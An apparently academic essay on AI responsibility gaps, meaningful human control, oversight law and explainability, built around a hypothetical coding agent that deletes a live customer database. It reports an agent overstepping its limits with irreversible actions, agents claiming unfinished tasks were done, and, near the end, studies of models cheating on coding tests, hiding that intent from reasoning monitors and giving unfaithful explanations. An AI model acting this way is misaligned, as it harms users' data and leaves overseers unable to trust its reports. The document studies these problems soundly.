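This is right about how runs begin, but starting something doesn't give a person control over how it goes. A driver knows that cars sometimes kill people, but if his well-maintained brakes fail for a reason no inspection could have revealed and someone dies, few of us would blame him just because he started the car. We can still ask him whether it was reasonable to drive that car that day.

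The engineer in the database case has a poor answer to the equivalent question because of the password. A colleague who had given the agent only the billing records, kept a backup and still lost data to an unknown fault would have a good one. Both pressed the button, so pressing it can't be what makes the engineer blameworthy. Knowing who pressed the button also becomes less useful the longer a program runs. If someone starts an agent in January and it is still launching other agents in June, the last human decision is five months old and may have had little to do with what went wrong. Calderonio says only that his argument helps to narrow the gap, which seems fair.

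### Is a culprit missing, or is control?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a distinct problem, and he asks those who believe in them to say more about when they occur and why they should worry us. A clear case is hard to describe. If the people who built or used a machine took too great a risk, we can blame them for taking it. If they took every reasonable care and it still did harm, perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as when a well-tested drug causes a reaction that no doctor has seen before. Anyone who sees a gap in the second case has to explain why someone must be to blame for an accident when the machine involved had learned its behaviour.

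Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there are responsibility gaps. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), they argue that the harm these machines cause is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think control may be missing instead. An autonomous machine steers its own behaviour, but it should respond to reasons in something like the way we expect of a responsible person. If it falls so far short of this that the risk is morally unacceptable, they call the shortfall a control gap. Baum, Kiener and colleagues take the same view of AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), and say that the task is to build systems with an acceptable level of risk rather than to find someone to blame.

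I think this is a better question to start from, partly because people can ask it before any harm is done, whereas they look for a culprit only afterwards. The coding agent had a control gap as soon as it could delete tables and nobody could rely on it to stop when it had good reason to. Its developer could have discovered that before anyone lost data. A control gap can also exist when it is clear who is to blame, for example when a firm knowingly sells a dangerous program. But the idea doesn't provide a way to decide which risks are acceptable. The subscription company's customers would probably tolerate less risk to their records than the agent's developer would.

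John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but welcomes some of them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) is about decisions in which people must neglect something important whatever they do. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. She might persuade herself that the choice was easy, pass it to a colleague, or make it and live with it. Danaher thinks a machine could make some of these choices and spare people the burden, but only if we accept that nobody is then fully responsible for the outcome.

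That has some appeal for the ventilator, although somebody would still have to decide what should count in a patient's favour, so the tragic choice might only move from the doctor to a committee. It doesn't help the engineer at all, because weighing an hour's work against the whole customer database isn't a tragic choice. Companies would also have an obvious motive to describe ordinary cost-cutting as tragic.

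### Control at a distance

These replies leave open how much control people ought to have. Diplomats and campaigners needed an answer for weapons, and settled on the phrase "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, on British weapons, and say that it was a central theme of United Nations talks by the following year. The phrase was popular, but engineers could not tell from it what to build.

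In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to turn the idea of meaningful human control into something designers can use. They first argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control anything. A person with more influence may still lack control if she has no idea what the system can do.

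However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people can control something from far away and long beforehand, provided that it responds to the right considerations and somebody understands it. This is their reply to some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, who want a human operator to initiate each attack shortly before it happens.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their two conditions, tracking and tracing, from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. That idea was about processes inside one person's head, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by counting the machine as part of the process by which people act. Tracking adapts the requirement that the process respond to reasons, and tracing adapts the requirement that it be the person's own.

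### Tracking: would it have acted differently?

A system tracks a reason when it would behave differently if the reason were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they wouldn't believe it if it were false. Their clearest example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did this very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the snow. A good record therefore doesn't show that a system tracks the right thing, and we have to ask what it would do in situations that haven't come up.

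The system must track both facts and human reasons. For example, an autonomous weapon would have to not only detect whether there are children at the target but also hold its fire because of them, if that is what the relevant people have reason to want.

In the database case, the relevant reason was that the repair must not destroy the customers' records. As far as we can tell, the coding agent would have issued the same command if the tables had been a spare copy that nobody needed. Whether the tables were needed mattered a great deal to the company but didn't affect what the agent did, so tracking failed.

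The agent would meet the condition if it checked what the tables held and whether a backup existed, rebuilt a spare copy without asking, and asked before it touched the only copy. It would have to do this reliably, not just when the instructions happened to use the right words. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system is perfect and that people have to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose.

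The company could also have saved the records by blocking all deletions in the live database. The "system" in their theory includes such arrangements as well as the program, so the block would count as a kind of tracking. But it would be very crude, because it would also stop deletions that the company had good reason to make, such as erasing a customer's data at his request.

Under the definition, the reasons must be human, but they could be an operator's, a designer's or a legislature's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can disagree about whether an automated car should track only the written traffic rules, or also other drivers' informal habits, or even its owner's quirks.

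A person can be responsible for what a machine does even when the reasons it tracks are bad ones. Suppose a commander uses a weapon to carry out an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants for the reasons she has, and that she is clearly guilty. Baum and colleagues report an objection from Veluwenkamp that a system should track the reasons that actually count for or against an action, not whatever reasons motivate someone. The weapon doesn't track reasons in his sense, but the commander is no less guilty, so that kind of tracking can't be what makes her responsible.

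### Tracing: does anyone understand it?

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that people may rightly blame him or her for those effects.

The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person's earlier and later actions to the actions of several people connected by machines. A pilot, for instance, may have to rely on a collision-avoidance system in an emergency. He should check before he flies that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, and if he skips the check, he may be responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. But he has to trust engineers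 and inspectors about much of this, and if he did his part, the responsibility may trace back to one of them. Designers also owe it to him to make the check feasible.

Tracing fails in the database case if the people with the right knowledge are not the ones who feel responsible. Suppose the developer's staff know that their agent will do almost anything to finish a task, but assume that customers are responsible for restricting its access. The engineer knows that she will have to answer for the run, but has never heard of the agent deleting anything and had no way to find out. The manager knows only that he has signed a form. Together they understood everything they needed to, but none of them was in a position to understand all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and the military personnel who use it.

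The condition would be met if the engineer had tried the agent on a copy of the database, seen it clear the tables, and realised that customers would hold her to account if she let it do the same to the real ones. She could then prevent the harm and would have a reason to.

How strict the tracing condition is depends on what "in a position to understand" means. If there was a warning on page 40 of the manual, the engineer arguably was in that position, but then tracing would hold for almost any product with a manual. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want something stricter. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can obey the law in that particular area, whether anyone could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could take over its software.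 They doubt that commanders can currently judge all this, even if official procedures require it.

A person can be to blame even when only one of the two conditions is met. Suppose the engineer runs her test, watches the agent delete everything, and then gives it the unrestricted password anyway because she wants to go home. Tracing is satisfied but tracking isn't, so the agent is not under meaningful human control. Yet she is more to blame than in the original story. Like the drunk driver, she is responsible because she controlled whether to create the danger. Responsibility therefore seems to require less than meaningful human control does. The theory is more convincing as a standard for what people should build than as a test of whom to blame afterwards.

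### Four properties to design for

To help engineers build systems that track reasons, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a team can work on. They illustrate these properties with two imaginary products. One is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself but whose driver is supposed to stay alert throughout. The other is hiring software that scores recorded interviews by the applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice, with no explanation of how it does so.

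| Property | In the car or the hiring software | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| People have spelled out where the system should and should not operate, and it stays within those limits | Employer and applicants may disagree about whether software should judge faces at all | The agent may change billing records, but may not make irreversible changes to live data |
| People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | It is dangerous if the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge | "Repair" has to exclude destroying the records, for the program as well as for the engineer |
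| The people responsible have the authority and the ability to control the system | A driver who has stopped paying attention may be allowed to take over but unable to | Somebody is awake during the run and can stop it |
| The system's actions link back to decisions by people who knew that they were responsible | A record shows who set the passing score | A record shows who chose the password, the unattended run and the training |

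The first property adapts the operational design domain, a car-industry term for the conditions in which an automated car can drive safely. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits, because a system can do many things that it shouldn't. A hammer can be used as a weapon, but everybody knows what it is for, whereas the proper use of hiring software is much less obvious.

The third property involves a rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A moral crumple zone breaks this rule because it is a person with a lot of responsibility and very little ability. The rule would also clear the engineer of blame for failing to stop the agent at three in the morning, but not for handing over the password, which she had the authority and ability to withhold. But a company could comply with the rule without making its customers any better off.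 It could announce that nobody is responsible for overnight runs, and then no employee would have more responsibility than ability.

The fourth property rules out that move, because each morally important decision must belong to somebody who knows it at the time, and the decision must be easy to find afterwards. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more than the original tracing condition required. The requirement is manageable for a password, but it would be much harder to meet for the coding agent's tendency to finish what it starts. That tendency may have come from thousands of small training choices, none of which looked like a moral decision to the person making it.

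The four properties came from brainstorming across disciplines, from engineering to ethnography, and the two products are hypothetical. So we don't yet know whether teams that aim for these properties build systems that people control better.

### Losing the ability to control

The third property assumes that people can keep the ability to control the machines they work with. Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that AI weapons gradually take this ability away. She thinks most of the debate treats a weapon as a tool that only carries out its user's decision, and so leaves out how the weapon changes the way the user decides.

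One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles, which aims to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than soldiers can by hand. The software offers the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from but doesn't fire, and the army stresses that a human pulls the trigger. Schwarz sees that person less as a controller than as another component, choosing among the machine's options at the machine's pace. She groups the resulting limits on moral judgement as cognitive, epistemic and temporal.

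Descriptions of a military programme show what its sponsors wanted, not how operators behave. But the point about time is hard to dispute. Someone with a few seconds to approve a target can't find out whether the man in the picture is a farmer, and giving her ten minutes would defeat the purpose of a system the army bought for its speed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could agree with all of this, because they never thought an operator's presence was enough. They would say that such a weapon isn't under meaningful human control and that nobody should use it that way. Schwarz's argument is therefore a better objection to the hope that every weapon can be made controllable than to their definition.

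Another objection is that this approach rests on the wrong idea of agency. It assumes that people have certain capacities, such as reasoning and moral judgement, and that putting somebody with those capacities in charge of a machine makes it safer. But an air-defence operator can't judge whether a missile is coming without a radar screen, so her judgement already depends on a machine. She is also capable of getting tired, losing skills she no longer practises and trusting the screen too much, and nothing guarantees that she will use her better capacities at the crucial moment. On this view, we should define agents by their actual impact, so an ultrasound scanner is an agent only when a doctor relies on its images.

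The remark about tiredness is correct, and anyone who designs a job for a human supervisor should take it seriously. But the criticism of tracing goes too far, because tracing requires that somebody understood what the whole arrangement could do, even if that person relied on instruments and wasn't the sole cause of the outcome. We also can't use impact to decide who owes the customers an explanation, because the password passes the impact test as easily as it passed Latour's.

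Ben Green's objection is more practical. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that tell officials to oversee the software their agencies use. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty software seem legitimate. An agency can buy a doubtful program, appoint somebody to check its outputs and point to that person when critics complain. Before an agency uses a program, Green would require it to justify using the program at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. By that standard, the manager's signature on the overnight run would not be adequate oversight without evidence that such signatures prevent errors.

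### Setting terms before the agent starts

Oversight is harder still when a program takes hundreds of small steps an hour. Baum and colleagues discuss an AI secretary that sorts a professor's mail, drafts her replies and declines meetings. If she approves every step, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only looks at a summary once a month, she may find out too late that the secretary has been turning away her students. Each refusal was reasonable on its own, for example because her calendar was full, but students tend to ask at short notice, so together the refusals cut them off from supervision.

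They describe this as a failure to track distal reasons, a term from earlier work by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. A proximal reason bears on one action, like the clash in Thursday's calendar. A distal reason is a broader plan or commitment, like the professor's duty to her students. A program can respond perfectly to proximal reasons while ignoring distal ones.

Their remedy is for her to set terms before the program starts. They call these terms a normative agenda and give it four kinds of content, which the engineer might have filled in like this:

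- **Purposes:** correct the double billing.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** read and change billing records only.
- **Considerations:** keeping customer records intact matters more than finishing tonight.
- **Escalation triggers:** stop and wake somebody before any step that nobody can undo.

After each run, the engineer would compare what the agent did with the agenda and revise the agenda to cover anything it had missed. A written agenda isn't enough, because something has to make the agent comply. That could be its training, limits built into it, or barriers around it, and Baum and colleagues want all three. With the unrestricted password still in place, nothing would have enforced the second line of the engineer's agenda.

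Baum and colleagues also reply to Matthias by distinguishing being to blame from being answerable. They hold that the person who sets the agenda is answerable for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper, calls this strict moral answerability. David Shoemaker would object that a person can't be answerable for a harm that she had no opportunity to avoid. Following Kiener, the paper answers that the professor had no opportunity at the moment of harm, but had one earlier, when she could take precautions against harm of that type.

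It seems right that she owes her students an account, and that "I was careful, and here is what I did" could be a complete one. This doesn't refute Matthias's argument if by responsibility he means blame. Baum and colleagues say that compensation is a separate question.

The account covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out cases in which several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge, such as the subscription company with its engineer, manager and outside developer, and most companies that use coding agents. Baum and colleagues also think that present systems probably don't meet their conditions. They mention a live test in which agents reported finishing tasks that were not finished, which would make any later reading of the record unreliable. They conclude that people should put off using such agents where the stakes are high and the conditions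 can't be met. They also admit that a written agenda can become a ritual that only looks like control, which was Green's complaint about official policies.

### Article 14 and the weapons talks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the firms that develop or market a high-risk AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

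The law requires ability as well as authority, which is close to the third property of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. It contains much less on whether oversight works in practice, which was Green's concern. Hiring software is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a coding agent that repairs bills probably isn't, so Article 14 would not have protected the customer database. Baum and colleagues argue that an agenda set in advance could help firms comply when a high-risk system is an agent. They leave open whether an organisation that writes such an agenda might "substantially modify" the system and so take on the duties of a provider.

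These duties do not yet apply. The first would have applied from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The talks on autonomous weapons have been slower. The subject has been on the agenda of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and a group of governmental experts has worked on it there since 2017. According to Schwarz, the parties agree that a human should keep a meaningful or appropriate level of control. They don't agree on what that means. Liu and Xu write that no definition is generally accepted and that the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and vague. Drafts from the expert group have instead used "context-appropriate human judgement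 and control", which leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

The group's current mandate is to formulate elements of an instrument, which may or may not be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block any wording that would commit it to more control than it wants to keep.

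## Should explaining a machine aim at giving people back control?

Anyone overseeing a machine needs some idea of why it does what it does, so calls for human control usually come with calls for explanation. But people ask for different kinds of explanation, and on the morning after the deletion they could have asked for any of three.

A technical explanation describes how the program got from a billing error to an empty database. The logs record the program's steps but not what happened inside the language model when it produced the plan, which a fuller explanation would also cover.

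A history of the human decisions describes how the program came to be able to do this. It would include the password, the approval of the overnight run and the training that made the program finish what it starts. Hornborg's version would also include who saved money by employing too few engineers. Someone could write this history without examining the model's internals.

A justification gives the people who were harmed the reason anyone thought it acceptable to treat them this way. It may not have been acceptable, in which case the customers should get an admission and some repair. Neither of the other explanations can provide such a reason. Even if the model assigned a high probability to a command that clears tables, that gives a customer no reason to think anyone took care of her records.

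Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) work mostly on technical explanations. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, divide XAI methods into two groups. Some researchers build transparent models simple enough for a person to work through by hand, such as a formula with a few readable variables. Others leave the model opaque and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation after the decision. This explanation might identify the feature that counted most, or the smallest change that would have reversed the result.

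### The argument from control

Put as premises, the case for making machines explain themselves looks like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it.
2. They control it only if they understand why it does what it does.
3. An explanation gives them that understanding.
4. So machines should come with explanations, to keep people responsible for what they do.

The premise about responsibility is too strong, because the engineer can be to blame for a careless setup without having controlled the deletion. A defender could make the weaker claim that people can take on more responsibility when they have more control.

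Somebody in control of a machine has to know roughly what it will do and what she can do about it, but doesn't have to know how it works. A rider controls a horse without knowing any neurology, because she can predict how it will respond to the reins. The company could have saved its records by blocking delete commands, without understanding the model. People can learn what they need to know from a technical explanation or from a trial run on a copy of the database.

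Even if all the premises were true, they would show only that control requires an explanation, not that an explanation is enough. If someone had emailed the engineer a perfect account of the program's plan at one in the morning, she would have been asleep and unable to act on it.

### A daughter who hits and a daughter who dances

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) examines lists of AI principles published by Microsoft, Google and several campaigning organisations, many of which ask for AI to be "explicable". Robbins thinks the purpose of this demand is to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a machine's decisions. This is a narrower idea of meaningful human control than tracking and tracing. He claims only that the demand for explanation assumes this idea, not that it is the best one.

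If explaining a machine is meant to give people back control, the explanation has to cover why the machine did something, not how. When his daughter hits her brother, Robbins wants to hear that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal, not that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity. Like the description of the arm, the published description of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the game of Go, covers how the program selects a move but not why it chose a particular one.

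The explanation also has to go to the person who uses the system. If a program detects a brain tumour, a map of the parts of the scan that counted most may help the physician, who is responsible for the diagnosis, but it will mean little to the patient. A loan applicant may learn that his debt-to-income ratio counted against him but be unable to tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. Robbins allows that the applicant should sometimes get an explanation anyway, for example so that he can contest the decision, but that explanation won't put anyone in control of the program.

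Robbins then argues against requiring all AI to be explicable, because we ask for explanations of particular decisions, not of everything a decision-maker does. His daughter has to explain why she hit her brother, but nobody minds if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. He sees no need for explanation when a bank's program locks a credit card until the customer confirms a purchase. A strict rule would also take out of service a program he describes that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. By his figures, it recognised 93 per cent of cases, against 73 per cent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster.

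Robbins says this program can't cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the operator is no worse off than without it. But he concedes in a note that an operator might stop listening for the signs herself once a program does it for her. A patient could then die because the program missed the arrest.

Robbins's last objection is the "catch" in his title. A person who checks a machine's reasons must already know which reasons are acceptable. But if she knows that, Robbins argues, a programmer can write those reasons into conventional software, and machine learning is unnecessary. For example, a bank that knows it should consider income but not height can program that rule directly.

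This objection seems to confuse recognising a bad reason with listing all the good ones. An editor can see that a sentence is clumsy without being able to write down rules for producing good sentences. Nobody could have listed every consideration in repairing unfamiliar billing code, which is presumably why the company used a coding agent. But any engineer who saw "clear the only copy of the customer table" would have known to refuse. The objection is more convincing for loans, where the list of acceptable considerations is fairly short and the law settles part of it.

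Robbins's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the catch, is to work out first which decisions need an explanation and keep opaque systems away from those. Under this rule, the coding agent would not have been allowed to make an irreversible change to live data. Robbins also points out that explanation isn't always the right remedy for a faulty program. Software that classifies moles as malignant or harmless did better than dermatologists overall but worse on dark skin. Testing it on more patients would have revealed this, but explaining its classifications would not, because it didn't use skin colour to make them.

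### Herbert disagrees with the computer

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) defend explanation for cases in which a machine recommends and a person decides. Their example involves Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management position.

Suppose a fully automated system rejects April because of her race and gender. Its developers may have tested it thoroughly and had no way to foresee this. It may even be the least biased system anyone could build, with errors only for a few rare combinations of traits. In that case nobody seems to be to blame. Baum and colleagues want to avoid this for two reasons. People who can be blamed have a motive to be careful, and April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should have someone she can justly be angry with. Baum and colleagues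 therefore want Herbert to make the final decision.

Putting Herbert there isn't enough, because he may not meet the knowledge condition for responsibility. If he follows the system's recommendation without knowing what it is based on, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. He could learn this from an explanation. Even if the system never used her race directly, he might become suspicious on learning that her college, hobbies and postcode had counted heavily.

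The explanation matters most when Herbert's ranking differs from the system's. Herbert ranks April among the best three applicants, but the system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whatever he does. He could compare the system's past record with his own, but Baum and colleagues reply that the two may be equally good, and that it is often hard to establish whether a past hiring decision was right. If the system is useful only when its ranking matches his, the company might as well not have it.

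Baum and colleagues think the system should give reasons, as a human adviser would. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are whatever someone acts on. A person who eats spinach because she mistakenly thinks it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason. The system may also be mistaken, so Herbert needs its motivating reasons to find the error. It may be wrong about April's work experience, or it may have the facts right but give them the wrong weight.

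Herbert also needs to know how the reasons fit together. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. If the system reports only that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, Herbert can't tell whether the bribe counted against her or just stopped her degree from counting in her favor. He might agree with one and not the other.

When Baum and colleagues speak of a ranking program's reasons, they mean information that plays a certain role in producing its output. They don't claim that the program is aware of anything. This information is hard to extract from an opaque model, so they suggest building a simpler system that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar applicants, and taking the reasons from that. But two systems can give the same recommendations for April and people like her while relying on different information. Herbert would then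 be weighing considerations that had no part in the ranking.

Herbert's job is also easier than supervising an agent. He makes one decision at a time, can take a day over it and has the authority to overrule the machine. Baum and colleagues accept that this approach won't work when there is no time for an "explained handover", as when a self-driving car has to react at once. They would tolerate a responsibility gap for such cars if the cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, but not for autonomous weapons. A program that runs hundreds of commands a night is more like the car than the hiring software.

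### What April is owed

April has little part in this argument except as somebody who might blame Herbert. Coeckelbergh gives a larger part to the people affected by an action, whom he calls the "patients" of responsibility. They may demand reasons for what others did to them with AI, and he thinks this demand may be the main justification for explainability. On this view, April is owed an explanation because the company rejected her, whether or not the explanation helps Herbert to control anything.

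The meaning of "responsibility" supports the same conclusion. *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (2020) defines the word, in its minimal, etymological sense, as being answerable. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) distinguishes three dimensions: being the author of an action and liable for it, having a duty of care, and having to justify one's conduct with good reasons. Buddeberg finds that the debate about AI has concentrated on authorship and liability, and only to some extent on justification.

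An explanation that serves answerability differs from one that serves control. The subscription company's customers could not have stopped the run and can't stop the next one, and a diagram of the model's inner workings would not help most of them. They want to know who put their records at risk, why, and what the company will do about it. The answer can come the next day. A program could draft it, but it has to come from someone who can take responsibility, for example by giving refunds.

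Baum and colleagues doubt that an answer would satisfy April. They think she should also be able to resent someone and call for blame. They may be right, but she needs the answer first, because until she knows what Herbert saw on his screen, she can't tell whether to resent him, the developer or the director who bought the system.

### Did anyone have control before?

Talk of giving control *back* suggests that people used to have it. Fifty years ago, a bank manager could refuse a loan because of the applicant's accent and give no reason. The applicant had no control over that decision, and the manager may not have known why he made it. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for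 their reasons.

Long before the subscription company used a coding agent, it kept its records in database software whose inner workings nobody on its staff understood. This fits Latour's view that no one is in command in the realm of techniques.

Some people have lost control they once had, such as a soldier who used to pick out targets himself and now confirms a machine's choices. In other cases, one can argue for giving people control without claiming they had it before. A company has good reason to want control over a program that can delete its customer list, whoever controlled the previous one. But the objection does rule out a misleading standard. If a bank's new program gives partial reasons for its refusals, the fair comparison is with what its managers used to tell applicants, not with a manager who knew all his own motives and shared them.

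### Explanations that point at the wrong person

Lima and colleagues agree that responsible use of AI requires explainable systems, but they think post-hoc explanations can make the wrong parties look responsible. They base this argument on philosophy and earlier experiments, including some of their own, and report no new experiment.

Part of their worry is that an explanation may lead people to blame the machine. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, blaming people means responding to the reasons they acted on. A program that gives reasons for its decisions looks as if it acts on reasons, so people may blame it. An explanation can also make a program look more capable, and people tend to blame those who seem like they could have prevented a harm.

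Explanations also raise a concern about the people affected by a decision. Some post-hoc explanations tell a rejected applicant what would have changed the result, for example that he would have got the loan with £5,000 more in savings. Because this seems to give him control over the outcome, the next refusal may look like his own failure, even if he couldn't save the money and so had no more power than before. Researchers have promoted such explanations because they are supposed to empower people. Designers also choose what an explanation includes, so a firm that wants to escape blame can direct attention to the program or to the applicant.

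The subscription company could do this in one sentence, by telling its customers that they would still have their invoices if they had downloaded them. That would be true, but it is about what the customers did, and the company owed them an account of its own conduct.

The worry about machines looks less serious given the experiments on blame. People who blamed an AI system often blamed its developer too, so blaming a program doesn't necessarily clear anyone else. The worry about the people affected is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require anyone to mistake a program for a person. It is still untested, but an experiment would be easy to design. Some readers would see the sentence about savings, others would see a bare refusal, and both groups would say whose fault the refusal was.

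The same thing could happen to Herbert. Without an explanation, he could say that he didn't know the system's reasons. If the company showed him those reasons but gave him only ninety seconds per applicant, he would lose that excuse and become a moral crumple zone, because the company could say afterwards that he knew.

Lima and colleagues propose that developers prefer models that people can follow from the start, and test explanations on the people who will receive them. They also propose that the law set out in advance the duties of designers, users and the people affected. Explanations, they suggest, could state that the program lacks agency. This might reduce blame for the machine, but it would not help the applicant who can't raise the money.

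### Do explanations improve control?

There is good evidence that the right display improves understanding. Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, showed about 45 people a video of a small wheeled robot searching a room for humans. About half also saw a live diagram of the robot's plan, showing which part was active. This group averaged above 3 on a six-point measure of how well they understood the robot, while the others averaged below 2. People who watched the robot in person also understood it better with the diagram. In one condition, better understanding went together with a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking", which fits what Lima and colleagues fear. But nobody in the study had to steer the robot or stop it.

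Understanding a model better does not always help people catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, they were worse at noticing and correcting it than people who saw only the model's answer. The researchers suspected that these participants had too much information to look at.

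Explanations can also encourage overreliance, where people accept a machine's output when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

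Perhaps people take a plausible explanation as a sign of competence and don't check it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways to make them check, such as having them decide before seeing the machine's answer. Among 199 participants, these measures reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. People liked the most effective measures least, so a company that goes by user satisfaction would probably remove them.

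Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make checking easier. In five studies with 731 people, participants solved mazes with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and they made the error much quicker to spot. With a coding agent, the engineer would take longer to check three fluent paragraphs on why a rebuild is the best solution than a list of the tables about to be cleared, with the number of records in each and the date of the last backup.

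The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and teams did better at creating content. Teams also tended to gain when the person alone was better than the machine, and to lose when the machine was better. Whether the machine provided explanations made no significant difference.

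The meta-analysis suggests that people seldom turn an explanation into a better decision, but it doesn't show that explanations give people no control. Its results are about accuracy, and somebody who overrules a better machine is still in control, even though they use that control badly. The experiments also date from before mid-2023, when hardly anyone was supervising a program that worked alone all night.

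A 2025 study comes closer to that situation. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making the tests end early instead of passing them. A second model, assigned to look for cheating, caught about 95 per cent of cases when it could read the reasoning and about 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. A monitor like this could have flagged a plan to clear the customer tables before the command ran, if somebody had given it the power to stop the program.

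The researchers also tried penalising the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. When the penalty was strong, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The monitor was useful only while the reasoning reflected what the model was going to do.

### Are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

Researchers can test this by secretly influencing a model's answer and checking whether its explanation mentions the influence. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and, much like the shoppers with the stockings, gave plausible arguments for their choice that did not mention the pattern.

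Models trained to reason at length did somewhat better, but not well, in a test by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. The researchers slipped hints about the answer into the questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, and since reliability can change with training, somebody has to measure it for each model.

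Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, think a model's stated reasons can be useful even if they don't describe the process behind the action. They treat the model as a "proxy actor" whose account of its conduct auditors can question, although the people who trained and configured it remain responsible. They then investigate where that account comes from.

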